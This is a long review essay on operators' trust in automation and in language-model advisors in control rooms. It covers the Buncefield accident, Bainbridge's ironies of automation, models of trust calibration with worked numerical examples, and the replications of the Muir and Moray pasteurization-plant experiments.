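# Trust in automation and in AI advisors for operators: miscalibrated trust, transparency and what carries over to language models

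## Operators, automated aids and trust

Trust in automation is a field within human factors, the study of how people work with technical equipment. Its researchers ask when operators of power plants, grids, ships and aircraft rely too much or too little on automatic equipment, and what designers can do about it. The field took shape in the early 1980s, as computers moved into control rooms and cockpits. Researchers now also have to consider advisors built on language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language.

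In a typical case, a gas turbine shuts itself down and a screen in the control room shows an alarm code, L86CBPS_F_A. The operator, the person responsible for running the plant, asks in a chat window which signals and conditions produce this alarm. According to the answer, the alarm came from a mismatch between the measured position of a valve that bleeds air from the compressor and the position the controller had ordered. The operator can send a technician to the valve, check the answer first against the plant's recorded measurements, or ignore it and trace the control logic by hand, which can take a senior engineer hours.

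*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that the turbine maker GE Vernova has put into use at two gas plants. Fu and Gabriel ran it after the fact on a shutdown from October 2025. The assistant traced the control logic and listed the conditions that can raise an alarm seen in the shutdown, but it could not tell from the logic which of them had occurred. A separate program read the recorded values, which showed that a valve had not moved when the order to it fell from 100 to 40, because its measured position stayed near 97. An operator who relied only on the chat answer would have had a likely cause but no proof. The replay cannot show what an operator would have done with the answer on the day.

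### Automation that acts and advisors that recommend

For most of a shift, the operator in this scene controls nothing directly. A computer runs through the control logic every few tens of milliseconds, and the operator watches over it. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes a person who sets initial conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information from a computer that closes the control loop itself, which means it measures the process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for anyone. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the result. Pressing the "door open" button in an elevator is supervisory control in its simplest form. In a nuclear plant, electronic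 safeguards respond to the extreme failures, and the operator takes the follow-up actions and manages the less threatening failures entirely.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the advisor as a separate box, a "decision aid" that answers the operator's questions. He compared the controlling computer to the command staff of an organization and the decision aid to its research staff. The distinction matters for safety because when automation that acts goes wrong, it has already affected the plant, and somebody has to notice and undo the error. A wrong recommendation has no effect on the plant until a person acts on it, so the operator's judgment is the last barrier.

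Sheridan also saw that the aid and the operator may be looking at different things. Each receives its own selection of measurements, and either may lack some that the other has. He separated, too, how specific an aid's belief is from whether it is true. Suppose the plant can be in any of N states, all equally likely at the outset, and the aid assigns them probabilities p. Its "knowledge" in bits is then the uncertainty it has removed:

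K = log₂ N − Σ p log₂(1/p)

With 16 possible states, an aid that names one with certainty scores 4 bits. If it gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each, it scores 2.5. The formula does not use the plant's actual state, so an aid can score the full 4 bits and be wrong. Sheridan therefore needed a second measure, of how well belief matches truth, and so does an operator reading a confident diagnosis.

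### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of mismatch

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as switching the automation on, leaving it on or doing what it recommends. Trust and reliance often go together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to engage it, or may doubt an aid and use it anyway because the workload is too high to manage without it.

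Calibration of trust is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust can be too high or too low. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts two aids about equally, when one is right 60 percent of the time and the other 95 percent, has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of them.

Sheridan and Hennessy had already pointed out that operators can be guided only by how trustworthy a system seems to them. An operator who doubts a sound system spends extra time checking it and, past some point, prefers to do the job by hand. The two also cited a contrary result, in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite evidence in front of them that they did it better and faster themselves. They did not expect greater transparency to necessarily increase trust, and it should not do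 so when the system is poor. By transparency they meant display of a system's goals, activity, reasoning or expected results.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the failures their standard names when they distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-relying on it, and disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the operator's work. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) treats misuse and disuse as decision errors. A rational operator relies on an aid when doing so brings larger gains or smaller losses than working without it. Disuse is rejecting the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when the operator's own judgment would do better.

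The 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, is an example of misuse at an industrial plant. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by the British safety and environmental regulators, petrol was flowing into a tank on the night of 10 December. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three alarms on the gauge depended on its reading, so none sounded. Control room staff routinely relied on the alarms, and nobody noticed the problem. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow was inoperable. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the explosion and fire injured more than 40 people. Researchers call this an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Following an aid's wrong advice is a commission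 error.

Staff at Buncefield relied on equipment that they distrusted, so it is a less clear case of excessive trust than it seems. The gauge had stuck intermittently since August. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that staff used to set a timer for when a tank should be nearly full, because they could not trust the gauges and suspected that the switches would not stop the flow. An investigator who had asked them only whether they trusted the equipment would have predicted the wrong behavior.

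Lee and See mention disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost part of their benefit. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She does not report how well the automation ran, so the operators may have been right to switch. Her explanation is that operators who keep practising manual control know that they can take over, and that without this confidence the job is "very boring but very responsible".

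False alarms are another common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in one check in a thousand, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of checks when there is no fault. Over a thousand checks, it gives about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore it will usually be right, but will miss the real faults.

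When an automated aid gives its advice seems to affect whether people rely on it too much or too little, so it would be a mistake to sort operators into the trusting and the suspicious. Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides, each shown for three quarters of a second. In one study, the students saw a computer program's verdict before giving their own. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse (relying on the program too much) than disuse (relying on it too little). In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the verdict, then chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the program did far better, 81 percent chose their own. The experiments measured reliance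 differently, so the comparison is loose.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, attributed the problem to the operator's job, whereas the terms "misuse" and "disuse" make the operator sound like the weak part of the system. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In particular, the operator must check that the automation is working and take over when it is not.

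Operators need practice to take over manual control well. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary day.

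Operators' knowledge also fades without use. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must step in suddenly lacks this preparation and decides on minimal information.

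Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore use alarms to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, she observed, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty arises when the computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, since no person can then check those decisions as they are made. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task", because the operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the same judgment that the designer thought inadequate for making them.

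She extended the argument to advice. Operators who follow instructions react more slowly and act less coherently than those who work out the sequence for themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Checking the answer in the turbine scene is the cautious choice, but it also adds work.

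She recommended that operators practise regularly, by hand or on a simulator, and that automation be designed to fail obviously. Where operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient. This was an early argument for transparency, though she also wondered whether people learn less about a process when a display is so clear that they don't need to think.

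*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper with no experiment of its own, and its claims are unevenly supported. The claims about vigilance and manual skill rest on earlier studies, the finding about the aid that made things worse came from a talk, and the loss of knowledge between generations was a forecast. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and cites recent studies of sustained AI use that report fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. The paper describes this evidence as "emerging", which seems fair.

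### What a language-model advisor is made of

A language-model advisor for a plant combines the model with a searchable store of plant documents, a feed of live data and a chat window. When the operator types a question, one program searches the documents for matching passages and another fetches current readings and alarms. Software joins the question, the passages and the live data into one text, called the prompt. The model writes a continuation of the prompt piece by piece, and this appears in the window as the answer. Engineers call this use of documents retrieval-augmented generation.

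Several groups have built or proposed such advisors. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), software adds live sensor data to each typed question, and the sample question is whether it is safe to increase reactor power. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a similar aid for the control-room staff of a particle detector at CERN, which would draw on procedures and incident reports. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) holds that language models in control rooms currently work best as backup assistants rather than in direct control of the plant.

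Builders can choose how much to leave to the language model. In Fu and Gabriel's gas-plant assistant, fixed software searches a map of the control logic, which has 221,406 nodes at one site. The model helps to classify the question if simple rules fail, and it words the explanation. The assistant reads alarms and recorded data but cannot write to the control system. In an earlier version, the model planned its own searches. On 40 test questions, each run three times, the fixed design scored 94 percent for correctness and the earlier one 85. The fixed design also retrieved the same items on every run, while the earlier version's retrievals overlapped by 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical, and it occasionally answered without looking anything up. Software generated the questions and another language model graded the answers, so the scores are better evidence of how the two designs compare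 than of accuracy in the field.

An ordinary alarm only compares a measurement with a limit, and it can fail to sound when it should or give a false alarm. Rule-based diagnostic aids, the "expert systems" that Sheridan saw planned for nuclear plants in 1984, often store their knowledge as if-then rules. An engineer can read the rules and find the one that produced a diagnosis, and the same readings always give the same result. These aids are weak at diagnosing faults that nobody wrote a rule for.

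A language model has no such list to inspect. Most of its appeal is that it takes questions no designer foresaw, and its wording may change from one run to the next. It may also hallucinate, producing a fluent statement that is false or that its sources do not support. Retrieval reduces this risk but does not remove it, since the retrieved text may be irrelevant or contradictory, and the model may explain sound evidence wrongly. Unlike the gauge at Buncefield, which failed by giving no warning, a chat advisor can fail by giving a wrong answer that is well written and uses the plant's own signal names.

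Nearly everything researchers know about operators' trust comes from older automated aids, and it is unclear which findings hold for language models. Bainbridge's argument probably still applies, because it concerns operators who are short of practice and assumes little about the machine. Findings about how people learn when to trust an aid are less likely to carry over, because people learn this most easily when the aid's errors follow a pattern, and a language model's errors are hard to predict. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University reviewed 41 human factors papers. They suggest that the older research may be a useful foundation for work on language models in nuclear plants. They also call for experiments with human subjects, since nobody had yet studied how the specific risks of running a nuclear plant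 affect trust in a language model.

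## Theories of trust and of appropriate reliance

### Muir's model

The main theories of trust in automation borrow from earlier psychological research on trust between people. In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described how trust develops in close relationships. At first people base their trust on predictability, or whether they can anticipate what their partner will do. Later they judge the partner's dependability, which concerns character more than particular acts. In a mature relationship trust rests on faith, a general judgment that the partner can be relied on even in situations the couple has never faced.

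As Lee and See recount, Bonnie Muir argued in 1987 and 1994 that trust in machines grows through similar stages. An operator with a new alarm advisor would first watch whether similar questions bring similar answers. After some months, they might regard it as dependable for a certain kind of fault. Faith would mean following its advice in an upset unlike any they had seen it handle. Faith matters a great deal for safety because the operator has no track record to go by in an unfamiliar emergency.

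When Muir and her colleague Neville Moray tested the model in a simulated plant, they found the opposite order. Faith mattered early and predictability late, as *Revisiting Trust in Machines* also notes. Lee and See point out that the operators in that study had read a description of what the automation was for, which gave them grounds for faith before they saw it run. The same may be true of a language-model advisor, which operators are likely to know by reputation before they ask it anything. If so, their early trust depends on what other people have told them, and only later experience can correct it.

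### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See kept Muir's distinctions but dropped the fixed order. In their account, trust can rest on three kinds of information about an automated system. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An operator who reads a log of the turbine advisor's past answers has performance information, and one who knows that it searches the plant's control logic has process information. An operator has purpose information if they know that the advisor was built to explain alarms, not to decide whether a turbine is fit to restart.

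When people lack one kind of information, they infer it from another. Someone who sees a run of good answers, for example, may conclude that the method behind them is sound. Lee and See argue that trust with a single basis is more fragile than trust with several. Suppose the advisor gives a wrong answer because one of its valve documents is out of date. An operator who knows how the advisor works can distrust the answers that depend on that document and keep using the rest, while one who knows only its score can do little except trust all of its answers less.

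The comparison between trust in machines and trust in people is weakest for purpose. Trust in a friend depends heavily on the friend's loyalty and good will, and a machine has neither. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so operators can still ask what it is for. They add that people may attribute motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. A chat advisor speaks more like a person than any controller of the 1980s did.

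People turn information into trust through analysis, analogy and feeling. In analysis, they estimate how likely the system is to be right and what they stand to gain or lose, but experts seldom decide this way. Analogy takes less effort. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title, and they also rely on hearsay. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and a rumor that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect. In Lee and See's view, feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. They quote a process operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of the fire, and who said after computers arrived, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

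Misplaced trust is hard to correct by publishing an accuracy figure, because the figure addresses only the analytic route to trust. Operators may also class a chat assistant with senior engineers if it writes like one. Lee and See warned in 2004 that the way a computer interacts with people could lead them to put it in the wrong category.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir asked why trust varies between people and between occasions. They reviewed 127 experiments from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Yamani and colleagues consider this perhaps the most comprehensive model of trust in automation.

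- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. It varies with culture, age, gender and personality.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Some are external, such as the difficulty of the task or the complexity of the system. Others are internal, such as the operator's self-confidence, expertise and spare attention.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Operators bring some of it with them, from the system's reputation and their own expectations, and revise it as they see how reliable the system is and what kinds of error it makes.

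The evidence that Lee and See review gives little support to the idea that a plant could avoid over-reliance by hiring suspicious people. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, but it agrees with research on trust between people, which found that trusting people are no more gullible than others. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but they leave the question open.

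Trust and reliance also vary with occupation. In a study by Riley, pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. This is a reason for caution about the many experiments that use students in place of operators.

Risk can increase or decrease reliance on automation. Yamani and colleagues cite research in which people in high-risk situations relied on automation more than on human teammates, and other research in which higher risk reduced both trust and use. In some cases people became more accurate because they spent longer verifying the automation's responses.

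To bring language models into this picture, Yamani and colleagues take up a formula by Stanton and Jensen:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

Here T is the trust of a user u in a system with characteristics s, in a context a. UTP is the user's own potential for trust, which is close to Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user in that context. The formula is useful because it makes trust depend on perceived trustworthiness, which may differ from actual trustworthiness. It does not predict anything yet, because nobody has specified the function f. Yamani and colleagues suggest describing s as a sum of six attributes from a benchmark for language models, including truthfulness, robustness and privacy, but leave the weights to further research. A plain sum would be a poor choice for a control room because strong privacy could make up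 for false answers.

### Trust that is right on average

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to determine how much an operator should rely on an advisor, which none of these models settles. Trust has high functional specificity if the operator trusts each function or mode of a system according to what it can do, instead of holding one opinion of the whole system. It has high temporal specificity if it changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, including when the situation affects that capability.

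A made-up example shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose an advisor diagnoses plant upsets and is right 90 percent of the time. Nine-tenths of upsets are of common types, and there it is right in 95 percent of cases. In the remaining tenth, which are rare types, it is right in only 45 percent. The operator working alone is right in 80 percent of both. Over 1,000 upsets, the operator's policy makes this difference:

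| Policy | Correct in 900 common upsets | Correct in 100 rare upsets | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all advice | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Follow all advice | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Follow advice in common upsets only | 855 | 80 | 935 |

An operator who believes the advisor is right nine times in ten is exactly correct about its average accuracy. If they must either always or never take its advice, they should always take it, and they will make 100 more correct diagnoses than they would unaided. They will still make 35 more errors than an operator who knows where the advisor is weak, all of them in the rare upsets, where they make 55 errors instead of 20. In Lee and See's terms, their trust is well calibrated overall but lacks specificity. If rare upsets are also the dangerous ones, as seems likely in a well-run plant, a count of errors understates the harm.

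The third policy assumes that the operator can tell a rare upset from a common one, which is optimistic. Suppose they recognize 80 percent of the rare upsets, and so gain 28 correct diagnoses instead of 35. They also lose an average of 0.15 of a correct diagnosis each time they mistake a common upset for a rare one, because they rely on their own judgment, which is right 80 percent of the time, instead of the advisor's, which is right 95 percent of the time. If they make this mistake in 10 percent of common upsets, they lose 13.5 correct diagnoses, which is still less than they gain. At about 21 percent, the losses equal the gain, and the policy does no better than following all the advice.

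Operators will also be slow to learn from experience where the advisor is weak. An operator who goes through 50 upsets with it can expect about five rare ones. The chance that it gets at least three of those five right is 41 percent, so many operators would conclude that it handles rare upsets fairly well. This also assumes that they later learn the correct diagnosis.

### When a check is worth its cost

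Real operators have a further option, which is to check the advice before acting on it. A check takes time and attention, so it makes sense only if the expected saving is larger than the cost:

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Checking advice is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × d × L is greater than c. Here p is the chance that the advice is right, d is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss the operator avoids by catching it, and c is the burden of checking, in the same units as L. Suppose d = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 5. When p is 0.90, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 on average, so it is worthwhile. When p is 0.95, it saves 4, so it is not. The break-even point is p = 0.9375.

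These two values of p are the advisor's overall accuracy and its accuracy in common upsets. An operator who goes by the overall figure will therefore check every recommendation. Over 1,000 upsets, assuming operators otherwise take the advice, this costs 5,000 and saves 8,000, a net gain of 3,000. Checking only in the rare upsets costs 500 and saves 4,400, a net gain of 3,900. The first operator gains less because their trust is right only on average, so they also check in the common upsets, where checking costs 4,500 and saves only 3,600.

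If a wrong diagnosis could wreck a turbine and L is 1,000, checking is worthwhile even when the advisor is right 99 percent of the time. But a check that catches few errors is hard to justify. With d = 0.3 and the original stakes, it saves only 3 at p = 0.90. Missed errors are a particular worry with language models, because a reader may find nothing wrong with a fluent explanation. Comparing the answer with recorded plant data should catch more errors than rereading it.

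The rule also helps define complacency as checking less than a system's reliability and the stakes warrant. By this standard, an operator who stops checking a very reliable aid may be choosing well, though researchers disagree about how often that is so. The rule leaves out the harm done when a check wrongly overturns good advice, and the practice operators get from checking, which Bainbridge would have wanted to count. It also assumes that p is known, but operators find p hard to judge.

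### Signal detection measures

How often people accept advice depends on both whether they can tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates the two. An experimenter using it measures the share of correct advice that a person accepts and the share of wrong advice that the same person accepts.

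Suppose an operator accepts 95 percent of the correct advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice. The method converts each proportion into a z-score, which is a distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations. A proportion of one half has a z-score of 0, 95 percent gives 1.64 and 40 percent gives −0.25. Sensitivity is the difference between the two scores, and bias is their average with the sign reversed:

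sensitivity = 1.64 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.9

bias = −½ × (1.64 − 0.25) ≈ −0.7

A sensitivity of 0 would mean that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong and accepts both equally often. A value of 1.9 is fairly good. The negative bias means that the operator tends to agree with the advice.

A second operator accepts 80 percent of correct advice and 15 percent of wrong advice. Sensitivity is again about 1.9, but the bias is 0.1, close to neutral. The two operators tell correct advice from wrong advice about equally well, but the second needs stronger evidence before accepting a recommendation. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, the first operator rejects 45 good ones and accepts 40 bad ones, for 85 mistakes. The second accepts only 15 bad ones but rejects 180 good ones, for 195 mistakes.

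A bias toward agreeing is sensible when the advisor is usually right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. But if accepting a bad recommendation does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best bias for these two operators is zero, and the second operator does better. An operator with the wrong bias may only need to learn how harmful each kind of mistake is, while one with low sensitivity needs better evidence or training in how to read it.

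Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory want to use these measures for language models in nuclear plants. Because hallucinations may lead staff to misuse an unreliable model or disuse a reliable one, *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes signal detection theory as a common framework for comparing users' trust with the model's trustworthiness. If a model expresses confidence in its answers, an evaluator can measure how well that confidence separates true answers from false ones, and then how well operators separate them. If the model's sensitivity is high and the operators' is low, the operators are failing to use an available signal. If both are low, telling the operators to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

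Such measurements would need many wrong answers. An advisor that is right 90 percent of the time makes only about ten errors in 100 trials. If an operator accepts four of the ten, the operator's true rate of accepting wrong answers could plausibly be from about 15 to 70 percent. An experimenter can plant extra errors, but operators who notice more errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The usual formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally widely for right and wrong answers, which may not hold for a language model. Somebody must also decide whether each answer was right, which is easy for a valve position but much harder for a page of explanation that is mostly true.

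### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

The example, the checking rule and the signal detection measures are all based on the idea that operators should match their trust to what the advisor can do. Some researchers, including John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review, think this is the wrong target. Lee later worked with Erin Chiou of Arizona State University on what they call a relational account of trust. In their view, designers should support a continuing process of trusting rather than try to maximize trust or even calibrate it. In this process, the automation responds to the person, and the two can work out conflicts between their goals.

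Lee and See's older model treats the operator as someone who takes in information about a machine and decides whether to rely on it. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) accepts that this suits supervisory control, where the task is essentially to detect a signal, but thinks the model has reached its limit for systems that are more autonomous and more interactive. A chat advisor, for example, may drop its first diagnosis and offer a better one if the operator types that a technician has found the valve closed. How often the advisor is right then depends partly on what the operator tells it, so there is no fixed accuracy for the operator's trust to match.

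The relational account does not yet have a measure for this goal. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee try to supply one based on "responsivity", the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They propose five criteria: the machine should have the resources for its task and give timely warning when it does not, anticipate what the person needs, make the division of work clear, keep track of its context, and put shared goals first, even when these conflict with the user's goals. They acknowledge that no instrument for assessing responsivity exists, and their criteria are preliminary.

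Chiou provides much of the best reply by granting that narrow and broad concepts of trust can coexist. The narrow concept fits the task of an operator who has a few minutes to accept or reject a diagnosis. An advisor could also meet most of the criteria and adapt well to the operator's way of working but still be wrong, and the operator would need to know how often. Responsivity seems to be more a means to calibrated trust than an alternative to it. An advisor that reported when a situation was beyond its competence would give operators the information they lack in the rare upsets.

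Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object on different grounds. They argue that knowing a person's trust in an AI aid was well placed tells us little about whether the decision was good. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm coming, and an AI aid recommends the left path because it is shorter. The aid is right about the distance, so the hiker's trust is well placed, but the left path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt.

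Benk and Sokol explain the hiker's case with a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, people know the possible situations and outcomes, and know or could find out the probabilities. In a "large-world" problem they lack this knowledge and may not even be sure what they want. Calibration requires a fact about whether the advice was correct, a standard that stays the same while people use the aid, and a settled list of options. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world problems lack all three, and that many experimenters get around the difficulty by simplifying such problems until they have right answers. They also regard trusting an aid as only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience. An aid might be more useful if it helped with that choice, or with working out the goals, than if it named a path.

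One defense of calibration is to make it more rigorous. Guo and colleagues did this in 2024 with a formal account of reliance that compares people with an ideal decision maker who knows what each outcome is worth. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once somebody has settled the decision problem, which was already their complaint. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who found that studies of AI-assisted decisions often don't specify the problem participants have to solve, and concluded that such studies can describe what people do but can't rigorously establish what they should have done. Benk and Sokol think this conclusion excludes the settings of most interest.

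A stronger reply is that moving the aid to a higher level still leaves the question of trust. Suppose the aid helps the hiker list the options and leaves out "turn back". The hiker now needs to know how far to rely on its lists. Operators face the same question with an advisor that helps them frame a problem instead of diagnosing it. Much of what operators ask is also small-world. For example, recorded measurements show whether a valve moved when the controller ordered it to. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such well-defined problems, but they criticize its use as a general-purpose standard.

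Their argument is stronger for the rare upsets. In the worked example, the advisor was assumed to be right in 45 percent of them, but for a type of upset that nobody has foreseen, no one could know that number, so an operator could not match their trust to it. The operator may do better with a strategy that does not depend on the diagnosis, such as bringing the plant to a safe state and investigating afterwards. The table above omits this option and includes only following or ignoring the advice.

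## Experiments on trust in a simulated pasteurization plant

To find out whether trust follows what automation can do, researchers need a plant whose faults they control. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments with a microworld, a simplified computer simulation, of a dairy that pasteurizes milk. Other researchers have used the same simulated dairy since. Jieun Lee reprogrammed the task at the University of Tsukuba to repeat Muir and Moray's work, and her *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes it in the most detail.

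### The task

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, returns cooler milk to the main vat, and discards hotter milk, which has burned. The operator tries to pasteurize as much of the milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the main vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

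In Jieun Lee's version, the operator always sets the flow and temperature of the heating steam by hand, but can switch the pump between manual and automatic control during a run. The operator types in a target flow rate in manual mode, while in automatic mode a controller matches the pump to the incoming milk. John Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, gave participants in his experiments on such a plant three automatic controllers, and they chose between manual and automatic control for each.

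The pump and its display can each have no fault, a constant fault or a variable fault, which gives nine versions of the plant, one of them free of faults. With a constant pump fault, the pump delivers 10 percent more than the operator ordered, so an order for 20 litres per second produces 22. With a constant display fault, the screen shows 10 percent more than the true rate, so if both faults were present, it would show 24.2. Variable faults make the flow or the reading vary randomly around the correct value. Participants trained until they scored above 80 percent in four consecutive runs, then ran each version of the plant four times.

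After each run, participants answered questions by marking 100-millimetre lines that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". They rated how much they trusted the pump, as well as the qualities in Muir's theory: predictability (whether they could predict the pump's behavior from moment to moment), dependability (whether they could count on it to do its job) and faith (whether they expected it to cope with other conditions in the future). The computer recorded their score, how often they adjusted the pump and how long they left it in automatic mode.

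### Small faults and the spread of distrust

Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent people thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. An operator who trusts a pump less after a harmless fault may be reasoning well, because a small fault can be a warning of a larger one.

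Jieun Lee's replication partly supports this finding. Twelve male students took part, but three let the main vat run empty, which left nine to analyse. Their trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it had random errors, although their production scores barely differed, averaging 93.5 and 92.8 percent.

Faults in the pump itself had no clear effect on the students' overall trust, although they did affect trust in the original experiments. One likely reason is that the students could hardly see the faults. The random pump fault had a standard deviation of 2 percent, which is 0.4 litres per second at a requested flow of 20. A constant fault of 10 percent would be 2 litres per second at that flow, but 8 at the flows of about 80 shown on the original plant's display. In interviews afterwards, nine of the twelve students said they had noticed errors, but they could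 not say how pump errors differed from display errors.

Muir and Moray also studied how far distrust spreads. When one function of an automatic component went wrong, people lost some trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same plant or in other systems. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was specific to the component but not to the function. In the replication, Jieun Lee asked participants only about the pump, because the original experiments had found no significant effect on trust in the three-way valve. The replication therefore could not test whether distrust stays within one component. That claim still depends on very few people, as the correlations that Muir and Moray reported came from six participants.

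### Which quality predicts trust

The replication clearly failed to reproduce the earlier finding on the order in which trust develops. Jieun Lee found neither the order Muir had expected, from predictability to faith, nor the reverse order that Muir and Moray had reported. The table shows how much of the variation in the nine students' overall trust each quality accounts for on its own, as a proportion from 0 to 1.

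| Time of rating | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| After the plant without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability ranked first all four times. Part of its lead may come from the questionnaire, since asking whether someone can "count on the pump to do its job" is very close to asking whether they trust it. At two of those times, ratings of dependability and predictability also overlapped too much for the analysis to separate them properly.

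*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments with a reprogrammed pasteurizer. Neither supported Muir's original order or the finding that trust starts from faith, and dependability again seemed to matter most at the beginning. Jieun Lee also repeated the task with engineering students. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at most points, but faith became the best predictor when the students felt they understood how all the subsystems worked.

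That exception fits Lee and See's view that Muir and Moray's participants had faith in the automation early because they already knew what it was for. Neither experiment deliberately varied this knowledge, so the explanation remains a guess. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that trust in machines does not develop in one fixed order.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Jieun Lee's replication attempt as "failed". That is fair for the order in which trust develops but too sweeping for the other findings, such as the claim that trust depends on competence. In eight of the nine plants, the best predictor of trust in the replication was "responsibility" rather than competence. Students rated competence by whether the pump produced the flow the operator requested, and responsibility by whether it kept up the volume in the system. Competence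 mattered more to students who ran the pump by hand, and responsibility to those who left it in automatic mode. Each group seems to have trusted the pump for doing the job they needed from it, which is close to what Muir and Moray meant.

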